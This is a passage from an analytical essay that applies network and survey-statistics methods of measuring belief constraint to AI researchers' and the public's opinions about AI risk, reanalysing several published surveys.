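τᵢ is the person's leaning towards reaction i when nothing else affects it. ωᵢⱼ is the influence between two reactions, positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−energy), so consistent combinations have low energy and occur often.

Dalege and colleagues illustrate this with a voter, Bob, who thinks that Barack Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader. Someone then argues forcefully that Obama is incompetent, which changes Bob's leaning on that judgement from +0.3 to −0.3. The probability that Bob rejects "competent" is 62% if the links between the three judgements are weak (0.1), but only 38% if they are strong (1.0), because the other two judgements support it. By the same formula, strengthening the links lowers the probability that he rejects that judgement alone from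 24% to 2%, and raises the probability that he rejects all three from 11% to 33%. In this model, people with tightly linked beliefs rarely change one of them by itself.

In *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017), Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues measure how strong an attitude is by the global connectivity of its network, calculated from the average length of the shortest paths. They tested this on 18,795 participants' opinions of American presidential candidates from 1980 to 2012, estimating separate networks for people with different levels of interest in the campaign. The average path length was 2.44 in the low-interest groups, 2.07 in the intermediate ones and 1.80 in the high-interest ones. Groups with shorter paths also had more stable attitudes, and their attitudes predicted their votes better.

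This result resembles Converse's claim that people who think about a subject often have more tightly linked opinions on it. But each network describes a group and, according to the paper, represents individual members only if their own networks are similar. The result also doesn't show that the reactions caused one another, since a hidden variable with a stronger effect on interested people could produce the same pattern.

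### Tightness and consensus

*Beyond constraint* (Bertero, 2025) divides constraint into tightness and consensus, because opposite patterns can cancel out. Consensus is the degree to which different people link the same beliefs in the same direction, even if they disagree on the beliefs themselves. For example, if one party supports two policies and its rival opposes both, the voters of both parties link the policies in the same way.

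Suppose 50 safety researchers and 50 open-source developers answer two yes-or-no questions about whether powerful AI will arrive soon and whether governments should restrict who may build it. Among those who expect it soon, the safety researchers want restrictions because they fear an accident, while the developers oppose them because they fear that a few companies will control the technology.

| Soon / restrict | Safety researchers | Developers | Everyone |
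|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Yes / no | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| No / yes | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| No / no | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Ignoring signs, as Converse did, doesn't reveal these links once the groups are mixed, because the correlation across the mixed groups is zero. An analyst has to calculate the correlations within each group first. The mean of their absolute values is 0.6, which shows high tightness without consensus.

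Opposite links of this kind occur in real surveys. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) estimates partial-correlation networks for questions about race in the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys. One link joins the view that being Black brings advantages to the view that Black people have received less than they deserve. It has opposite signs in the mainly Republican and mainly Democratic groups that the statistical model identified. There is also considerable consensus, since 15 links appear in all three of the model's networks, which have 22 to 27 links each.

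Analysts often don't know in advance which people share a pattern. Correlational class analysis, which Boutyline adapted from the technique that Baldassarri and Goldberg used, looks for these groups by correlating people instead of questions. Suppose Ann answers the four statements about AI with 5, 5, 1 and 1 on a five-point scale, Ben with 4, 4, 2 and 2, and Cara with 1, 1, 5 and 5. Ben has a milder form of Ann's pattern and Cara reverses it, so the method puts all three in one class, although Ann and Cara disagree about everything. Dev answers 5, 1, 5 and 1. His answers have zero correlation with each of theirs, so he belongs in another class. With many respondents, an algorithm looks for the division that keeps the strongest correlations between people within classes.

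The method uses only the differences among a person's own answers. It excludes someone who answers 5, 5, 5 and 5, because those answers don't differ, and its treatment of someone who answers 5, 5, 4 and 5 depends on a one-point difference. It could therefore work poorly for people who strongly accept, or strongly reject, every claim about AI risk.

Bertero applied it to an Italian survey from just after the 2022 general election, with 2,253 respondents and questions on abortion, euthanasia, same-sex marriage, redistribution, globalisation and immigration. He expected less consensus than in a two-party country because Italian parties bundle these issues in conflicting ways. He found three classes:

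| Class | People | Tightness | How the opinions are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | 517 | about 0.45 | All six positively linked |
| Alternatives | 852 | about 0.35 | Support for globalisation goes with opposition to redistribution, immigration, same-sex marriage and euthanasia |
| Fragmented | 876 | about 0.25 | Weak links, with mostly negative ones among economic issues |

A statistical model with separate correlations for each class fitted the answers better than one with the same correlations for everyone. The test somewhat favours separate classes, because the algorithm had already sorted people by their patterns. Even so, when Boutyline and Vaisey ran a similar test on the American data from 2000, using classes from Goldberg's earlier technique, a single pattern fitted better.

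Bertero also found that left-right position and vote predicted a person's class better than age, sex, education, income and political interest did, but none of them predicted it well. Adding left-right position raised a common measure of fit from 0.005 to only 0.029, where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the size of the classes. The evidence for different belief structures is thus stronger than the evidence that party messages produced them.

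### Single answers and single people

An ordinary correlation treats every step on a belief scale roughly the same way, so it can miss lopsided relationships. For example, nearly everyone who is sure that people can switch off any AI might also dismiss the danger, while people who doubt this might hold a wide range of views about it.

*Response Item Network (ResIN)* (2024) describes a method that treats each possible answer as a separate node. A five-point question about switching off AI becomes five nodes, so "strongly agree" can have close links to other answers even if "disagree" has none. The nodes' positions show how each answer relates to the main division in the group. In tests on American data, the method reliably distinguished Democratic from Republican attitudes, even when one side's attitudes were organised very differently from the other's. Lüders, Carpentras and Quayle have used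 it to study how opinions on divisive American issues relate to political identity.

ResIN still needs answers from many people. Brandt developed the conceptual similarity task to study one person's beliefs, and he published it in 2022 and discussed it in his Niskanen Center interview. In the task, a person judges how similar pairs of political positions are, and researchers use the judgements as the links in that person's network. The four statements about AI would give six pairs to judge, and nine statements would give 36.

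Asking people to judge how similar two beliefs are comes closer to Converse's definition of constraint than a correlation across people does. However, a researcher who judges short timelines and high risk to be similar may only be reporting that other people tend to hold both beliefs.

An alternative is to ask the same person the same questions many times and see which answers change together. Dalege and colleagues point out that if someone's beliefs are very tightly linked, they may hardly change, which leaves too little variation for an analyst to detect the links.

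### What else can distort the figures

Random errors in people's answers lower all the correlations, as they did in Converse's comparison. Wording statements in the same direction can raise them, because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. If this habit accounts for 10% of the variation in each answer and is unrelated to people's opinions, a true correlation of 0.30 between two statements appears as 0.37. If one of the statements is reversed, making the true correlation −0.30, it appears as −0.17. A survey in which agreement always means more concern about AI will therefore make the beliefs look more tightly linked than they are.

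Near-duplicate questions have a similar effect. Adding the two rewordings of A to the original four statements raises the mean absolute correlation from 0.44 to 0.50, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

Small samples also inflate the mean absolute correlation. Even if two answers are unrelated, their correlation in a sample will usually be a little above or below zero, and ignoring the signs stops these chance correlations from cancelling out. Their average size is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of people. That is 0.02 for 1,543 respondents, 0.08 for 111 (the size of Field's sample), and 0.16 for 25, so 25 people with unrelated opinions would score about the same as the whole American sample from 2000.

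Network methods that remove weak links can err in the other direction. A small sample provides less evidence for each link, so the method removes more of them and the group looks less organised. Comparing a few dozen safety specialists with a thousand other researchers could be misleading on either measure.

Betweenness is especially unstable. Even with 1,543 respondents, Boutyline and Vaisey could only establish that support for limited government was between 11% and 67% as central as the most central belief. Their finding that ideological identity was the most central is convincing because it scored so much higher than the other beliefs.

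The choice of questions also affects these measures. If the survey of AI researchers had left out D, the mean correlation would be 0.32 instead of 0.44, and no premise would lie on a path between the other two. The partial correlations between premises would rise from zero to 0.30 for A and B, and to 0.22 for C with each of them. An analyst who saw only that network might conclude that researchers connect the premises directly, although the full table shows no link between them among equally worried people.

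## Are AI researchers' opinions on risk tightly linked?

Measuring constraint requires data on which answers the same people tended to combine. Few surveys of AI researchers report this, and most report only how many people chose each answer. Field's survey comes closest to providing it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded.

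His nine statements started out as things that AI experts said when they heard the standard arguments for existential risk. Field took 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and reworded the top nine so that people could agree or disagree with them on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three columns below are average ratings. (They come from before respondents read a short passage meant to test whether arguments would move them.)

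| Statement | Agree | Standard deviation | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral consideration | 57% | 1.17 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 1.18 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 1.07 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
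| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

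Field's sample looks typical on at least one question. About a quarter of the respondents thought that existing methods can produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

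A 10% response rate can still distort the correlations between answers, and the direction is hard to guess. If the people with the strongest feelings on both sides were the most likely to reply, the correlations will be too high. If sceptics mostly ignored the email, as Field suspects, the answers will vary less and the correlations will probably be too low.

### Two clusters of statements

Respondents who agreed that AIs will be tools also tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this set of beliefs the "controllable tool" view. The "uncontrollable agent" view combines the belief that self-preservation drives will emerge with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned. Opinions on when to build AGI fitted the same pattern. Respondents who wanted it built soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn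 AIs off, and those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

These links are unlikely to be due to chance. The nine statements make 36 pairs. If 111 people held unrelated opinions, fewer than one pair in a hundred would show a correlation as large as 0.25, the threshold at which Field draws a line in his diagram. The strength of the links is less certain. In a sample of this size, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.42.

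The diagram also can't show how tightly the whole set of opinions is linked, because Field included only the items with the strongest correlations. These were five of the nine statements and the question about when to build AGI.

The five statements are also of two kinds. Two are conclusion items about the overall danger (whether the risks are overstated and whether researchers should be concerned). The other three (tools, off switch, drives) are premise items, each about one step of the argument. Of the ten possible pairs, one joins the two conclusions and six join a premise to a conclusion. Another joins "AIs will have no drives of their own" to "drives will emerge", which are nearly the same question. Only the remaining two pairs, the off switch with tools and the off switch with drives, connect different steps of the argument. Field reports a positive correlation for the first of these.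 That single correlation is the most relevant evidence in the diagram on whether researchers bundle separate premises.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive may also be part of the bundle, since Field describes the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about as highly correlated with other beliefs. But this statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in ten years and isn't worried has no good way to answer it.

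The split into two clusters may come from the wording. Taken literally, Field's rule connects two statements only if their correlation is at least +0.25, so even a strong negative correlation would get no line. If a single attitude, somewhere between relaxed and alarmed, determined all five of each researcher's answers, the three relaxed statements would correlate positively with one another, and so would the two alarmed ones. Every correlation between the two sets would be negative. The diagram would then show two clusters despite the single attitude. If Field had asked whether catastrophic risks are *understated*, that statement would have switched clusters.

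### Are there two camps of people?

The clusters are made of statements, so they don't show that researchers fall into two groups. In the imaginary case above, most researchers could be in the middle of the scale and the diagram would look the same. Field's phrase "two distinct world views" nevertheless encourages the polarised reading found in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

His figures rule out the most extreme version of it. If half the respondents had answered 1 and the other half 5, the standard deviation would be 2. Equal numbers at every point of the scale would give 1.41. Field's standard deviations run from 1.03 to 1.32, so the answers are bunched more closely than that. (Two milder camps, at 2 and 4, could still produce figures like these.)

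Many respondents also gave answers from both clusters. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to look into it, but a person who holds both doesn't belong to either camp. Another respondent who fits neither camp told Field that the top misconception was blaming catastrophe on rogue AI rather than on slow harms such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

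In a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists, Luye Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the results, 20.6% were positive about AI, 9.5% were sceptical, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, and 28.8% had ambiguous views. These groups don't look like two opposed camps, and they suggest that hope and worry about AI aren't simply opposite ends of one scale. However, the questions covered AI's effects on society in general, so catastrophe might divide people differently.

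### How much do the safety researchers contribute?

Safety researchers make up 9.3% of Field's sample. The averages in their column probably come from only seven people, because all nine are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places (for example, 1.86 is 13/7 and 4.29 is 30/7), and no other group size below 14 would produce them.

Those few people can create a correlation in the whole sample even if nobody's answer to one statement depends on their answer to another. Compared with everyone else, they strongly reject both the claim that risks are overstated and the claim that we can always turn AIs off. Mix them with the rest, and people who reject one claim will be more likely to reject the other, simply because some of them are safety researchers. The size of this effect is:

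r from the gap = p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

Here p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between their average and everyone else's on the two statements, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Academics and industry researchers together average about 3.33 on "overstated" and 2.89 on the off switch, so the gaps are 1.76 and 1.60. The result is 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.76 × 1.60 / (1.19 × 1.32), or about 0.15. Field doesn't make this calculation. It uses only his published averages and leaves out the few respondents in other careers. If the correct share is seven people out of 86, the result is 0.13.

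If the correlation between these two statements were 0.25, just enough for a line, more than half of it could come from the gap between the groups, and the correlation within them would be only about 0.12. The overall correlation could therefore overstate how much ordinary machine-learning researchers bundle these opinions.

The same gap explains much less of the other links. It contributes about 0.07 to the correlation between "tools" and "overstated", and only 0.02 to the one between emerging drives and concern. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on emerging drives, only slightly above the academics' 3.35. Academics seem to accept nearly as readily as safety researchers that advanced systems will want to preserve themselves, but they are far more willing to believe that someone could still turn the systems off.

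Moral consideration is an exception because it barely correlated with the other beliefs. Field describes support for it as similar in every group, but safety researchers averaged 4.29 and the other groups about 3.3. The formula implies that this gap alone should produce a correlation of about −0.11 with "overstated". If the overall correlation is close to zero, then among everyone else there is either no link or a slight one in the unexpected direction.

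A correlation that comes from a gap between groups is a real correlation, and it would be unfair to criticize only Field for it. Converse's candidates came from two parties that disagreed about most of his issues, and some of their constraint presumably came from that gap. The effect would have been larger there, because p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for a sample split evenly between two groups, about three times its value for Field's safety researchers.

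### Familiarity and concern

Field argues that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. His main example is instrumental convergence, the argument about self-preservation. People who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so the two answers share about 5% of their variation.

The paper is inconsistent about how many experts knew the idea. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 37% knew at least a little about it, so more than 21% must have heard of it.

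Field found a bigger difference for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this concept, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But that 15% is only about four of 25 people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because a single answer of 4 would have put their average above 1.29. If all seven are among the 25, then about four of the remaining 18 agreed, or 22%. That is still well below 41%, but it is based on very few answers.

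The gap between safety researchers and everyone else could also account for most of the −0.23 correlation. If safety researchers were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the others, that gap alone would produce a correlation of −0.19. The 1.5 figure is a guess, though Field's chart shows safety researchers well ahead on safety concepts. Worry may also have led some people to the literature, rather than the other way round.

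Converse predicted that people who know a subject well would have more tightly linked opinions about it. Even if familiarity makes people more concerned about AI, that isn't evidence for his prediction, because concern can rise without the links tightening. Suppose that of 100 researchers who know the safety literature, 80 think AI is dangerous, 80 doubt that an off switch would work, and 64 hold both views. Chance alone would produce that overlap, so the correlation is 0. Of 100 researchers who don't know the literature, 50 hold each view and 40 hold both, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The first group is much more worried, but its opinions are less tightly linked.

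Testing Converse's prediction requires calculating the correlations separately for people who knew the concepts and people who didn't. Field doesn't report this, and his sample is too small for it. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better. If two opinions correlated at 0.25 among the other 88, they would have to correlate at about 0.63 among the 23 for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

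### Belief in AGI, worry and haste

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample. In the summer of 2024 they invited almost 100,000 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They asked whether AGI is inevitable (51% agreed and 24% disagreed) and included an open question about the one thing that most worried each person about AI.

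Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The second group was more bothered by hype, which 10% named, compared with 2% of the first group.

How strong the first link is depends on the coefficient. Take 100 people from each group:

| | Existential risk or alignment | Some other worry |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is inevitable | 5 | 95 |
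| AGI is not inevitable | 1 | 99 |

The ordinary correlation is (5 × 99 − 95 × 1) / √(100 × 100 × 6 × 194), or 0.12. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a coefficient of the kind that Converse used, divides the same numerator by 5 × 99 + 95 × 1, and gives 0.68. The percentages are rounded, so the true gamma could be from about 0.5 to 0.85. Gamma is high because people who worry most about existential risk or alignment nearly always think that AGI is coming, even though most people who think that AGI is coming worry most about something else. The ordinary correlation is low because so few people gave either answer about what worries them most.

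This one-way pattern makes sense, because people are unlikely to worry about a machine they don't expect anyone to build. Other results fit a simple bundle less well. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5% compared with 2%), which has little to do with the argument for catastrophe. They worried more about existential risk, but as a group they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, whereas in Field's clusters the wish for speed goes with dismissing the danger.

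These findings don't have to conflict. About 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named another worry, so the people who want to move quickly and the people who are afraid may be different groups who agree only that AGI is coming. If so, belief in AGI doesn't distinguish enthusiasts from worriers. O'Donovan and colleagues compare each opinion with belief in AGI, but they don't directly compare wanting to move quickly with being afraid.

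### Estimates without links

The AI Impacts surveys ask for probabilities, which should make links between opinions easy to measure, but nearly all of the best-known results are averages and shares. In a useful exception from 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic overall but did not dismiss disaster. Calculating a correlation would also require the share among non-optimists, but the nearly even split among optimists already shows that a person's general outlook is a poor guide to whether they take the worst case seriously.

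AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, gives results for 1,580 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower and 34% chose faster.

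The published percentages don't show whether the people who want to slow down are the ones with high risk estimates. The correlation between the two answers could be anywhere from −0.73, if nobody who wants to slow down gave at least 10%, to 0.70, if all of them did.

The survey contains an indirect sign that opinions on timing are loosely held. AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answers implied a 50% chance by 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answers implied a 50% chance by 2098. These dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

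According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts put these two questions to different respondents in earlier rounds. If it did so again, respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, many researchers' dates must have depended heavily on the wording. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear. Any measured link between short timelines and high risk could also depend on which question is used.

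A comparison with the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. There, 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control. Adding the answers about superintelligence and human disempowerment brings the total to about 10%. Yet half of the AI Impacts sample put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If the two samples were comparable, at most about a fifth of the people who gave such estimates would name anything of this kind as their main worry.

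O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. They would attribute any gap between researchers' estimates and their everyday worries to the question itself. Their criticism of the estimates is reasonable, but it may also be that many researchers believe the number they give and that it has little influence on what they worry about from day to day. In Converse's terms, the estimate would then be only weakly connected to the rest of the belief system.

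The 2023 survey could provide better evidence. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, and Tom Adamczewski has written open-source code for analysing them, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. With 2,778 respondents, the chance correlation between two unrelated answers would average less than 0.02. An analyst could properly test Converse's prediction by checking whether estimates of risk go with timelines, and whether they do so more strongly among people who have thought a lot about the subject. The two timing questions would have to be treated separately.

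Other studies of experts provide less evidence about how opinions are linked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The headline results show how high the ratings were, not whether experts who rated one risk highly also rated others highly. The study's Delphi method would also make any correlations harder to interpret, because participants answer in several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers in between, which tends to make their answers more similar.

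The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, raises a different problem because some of its questions ask members to predict what other members will say. A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the institute reworded one result to make this clear. The reworded result is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. A correlation between that answer and members' own fears would partly measure how they expect their colleagues to answer.

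*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to which Field contributed, reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that take over AI research. Twenty of them named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They largely agreed that systems would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Because they agreed so closely on the early steps, any link between their expectations and their fears could be hard to detect, as with Field's safety researchers.

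### How do researchers compare with Converse's candidates?

Field's 0.25 isn't directly comparable to the candidates' averages of 0.53 within domestic issues and 0.25 between domestic and foreign ones. Field's number is the minimum for drawing a line between statements he had already selected, while Converse averaged every pair. Converse also used a gamma-type coefficient, which usually comes out higher than an ordinary correlation for the same answers, as the AGI example shows in an extreme form. This difference may make Field's researchers look less constrained relative to the candidates than they are.

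The difference in survey items has the opposite effect. Converse asked about separate policies, while some of Field's statements nearly restate or reverse one another, which strengthens their correlations.

Field's nine statements as a whole are probably less tightly linked than the candidates' domestic opinions were, at least by the ordinary correlation. The statement on moral consideration appears in eight of the 36 pairs, and its correlations are close to zero. For all 36 pairs to match the candidates' average of 0.53, the other 28 would have to average about 0.68, which is high for single questions on a five-point scale. A narrower set of statements, limited to tools, the off switch and the size of the danger, might come closer.

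## Are the public's opinions on AI more loosely linked than the experts'?

Converse's theory predicts that the public's opinions on AI are more loosely linked than the experts'. Most people seldom think about how an AI system might acquire goals or whether anyone could switch it off, so their answer to one such question shouldn't help much in predicting their answer to another. Some opinions might even be correlated in the opposite direction from the one researchers assume, as the public's views on education and foreign policy were in 1958.

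However, Converse made an exception for questions about social groups, which people can answer from their feelings alone. AI isn't a social group, but many people have feelings about it. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025), 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

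### Sixteen worries on one scale

In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans that Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 things, from low-quality AI content and job losses to armed drones and superintelligence. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.48. A single factor accounted for about half of the variance.

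The second result follows almost directly from the first, so it isn't separate evidence. If all 16 ratings correlated at exactly 0.48, the first factor's share would be (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%.

Converse's candidates averaged 0.53 on domestic issues and his public 0.23. At face value, ordinary Americans' opinions on AI are nearly as tightly linked as politicians' opinions on policy were in 1958. But ratings of armed drones and plagiarised artwork can correlate even if nobody has connected the two, because people who worry about most new things will rate all 16 concerns high and relaxed people will rate them low. Participants also read a definition of each concern just before rating it, so people who had never heard of one could still answer from their general feeling about AI.

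A general level of worry counts as static constraint and is close to what Converse called a psychological source of constraint. But a person can worry about AI in general without having any view of how one danger leads to another. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on such views, and people can accept or reject each of its steps separately.

The question format probably strengthened the correlations too. All 16 questions used the same five options, and a higher rating always meant more worry. If a habit of giving high or low ratings accounted for a quarter of the variation in each answer, a true mean correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.48.

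A larger survey suggests that question format matters. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, analysed 5,255 Americans' answers to nine questions that Pew asked in August 2024. Six used the same five-point scale to ask how concerned people were about particular problems, such as bias or job losses. The other three had different answer options and asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

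Rafe and colleagues measured the links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It averages 0.37 among the six concerns but only 0.17 between the concerns and the other three questions. (V tends to be higher when a question has fewer options, so the shorter scales don't explain the gap.)

Some of the difference may arise because trust and regulation are different subjects from worry. But the question about excitement and concern measures general worry directly, and its links with the six specific concerns were only 0.20 to 0.27. If those concerns were merely expressions of a general worry, these links should have been among the strongest in the survey.

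### Risk, benefit and likelihood

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics working on AI about the same 71 scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs, promoting innovation or considering humans a threat. Each person received 15 scenarios at random and rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall.

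Averaging each person's ratings gives four scores, with six correlations between them. The table shows the mean of those correlations, ignoring their signs.

| Mean absolute correlation | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Among risk, benefit and overall value | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Between likelihood and those three | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| All six | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The public's opinions were slightly more tightly linked than the experts' on the plain average, the reverse of Converse's prediction. This difference comes from the top row: people who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* attributes this pattern, in both groups, to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge beneficial things to be less risky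 and risky things to be less beneficial. The heuristic works much like Converse's exception for social groups.

The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. On a scale from −100 to +100, a risk score 10 points higher, with the same benefit score, went with an overall rating of AI that was 3.6 points lower among the public and 2 points lower among the experts. A benefit score 10 points higher went with an overall rating about 7 points higher among the public and 6 points higher among the experts. Benefits counted about twice as much as risks for the public and three times as much for the experts. Risk and benefit together explained 82% of the variation in the public's overall ratings and 55% in the experts'. The experts must have been taking more into account or answering less consistently.

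The second row of the table fits Converse's account better. Experts who thought the scenarios likely also tended to find AI useful (a correlation of 0.40) and good overall (0.39). Among the public, these correlations were 0.14 and 0.04. Experts' beliefs about what AI will do were thus more closely connected to their opinion of it, except on risk. The correlation between likelihood and risk was 0.14 among experts and 0.21 among the public, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This link comes closest to the argument for AI catastrophe, and it was weak in both groups.

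PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports a similar result across scenarios instead of people. In a representative German sample, a scenario's perceived likelihood had little or no correlation with its perceived benefit or risk. Whether something will happen and whether it would be welcome are different questions, so the weak correlation isn't a sign of muddled thinking. The experts' stronger link could come from their choice of career, if people who expect AI to succeed and do good are more likely to work on it.

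The experts' average ratings varied more across scenarios than the public's. Experts judged some scenarios risky and others safe, while the public rated most of them as fairly risky. Brauner and colleagues take this as a sign that experts' views are more nuanced, but some of the difference must be sampling error. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so each scenario had about 25 expert ratings and 232 public ones. Individual ratings varied so much that an average of 25 would typically be off by about 13 points, compared with about 4 for an average of 232. The experts' averages would therefore be more spread out even if the two groups held identical opinions.

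Experts and the public mostly agreed on which scenarios were better. Their average ratings of overall value correlated at 0.86 across the 71 scenarios, and their ratings of likelihood at 0.73. They disagreed more about some catastrophic scenarios, with experts thinking it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control.

The experts were loosely defined. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through personal networks and published email addresses, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having only basic knowledge. The correlations also depend partly on which scenarios people were given. Someone asked about AI destroying humanity would report more risk and less benefit than someone asked about innovation, even if they felt the same about AI in general.

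### Sorting people into types

Latent class analysis, like latent profile analysis, looks for groups of people with similar answers. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden classes and that, within each class, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to her answers to the others. The probability of a set of answers is then:

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(answer to question j | class k)

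πₖ is the share of people in class k. A computer looks for the shares and answer probabilities that make the observed answers most likely.

Suppose that in one half of the population, 80% think AI will replace workers and 80% think it will lower wages. In the other half, 20% hold each view. If the two answers are unrelated within each half, 34% of the whole population will hold both views, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and the correlation will be 0.36. In the model, all of the constraint therefore comes from differences between the classes, which here are the two halves.

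Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues used this method in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which analyses a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked who would gain or lose from AI, including whether it would complement workers' skills or replace them. In *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026), Magistro names the four types they found. Complementers think AI will enhance what people can do, Substituters think it will replace human labour, Skeptics doubt it will have the promised effects, and Uncertains don't know.

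The types predicted opinions on policy. Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. The link between beliefs about AI and opinions on immigration is striking, because Converse found few links between such distant subjects among the public's opinions. Fear for jobs could explain both, but so could people's existing political outlook.

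Finding four classes doesn't prove that there are four kinds of people. The method can also divide a smooth range of opinion into steps, as seems to have happened with the Pew data. Rafe and colleagues also settled on four classes:

| Class | Share | Usual answers to the six concern questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, with the most trust and excitement |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
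| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Close to the top of the scale |

The last three classes contain 89% of the people and differ mainly in how worried they are. The model's fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most the researchers tried. They chose four because the improvements were shrinking and, with five, one class would have held only 1.5% of the sample.

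### The same questions for scientists and citizens

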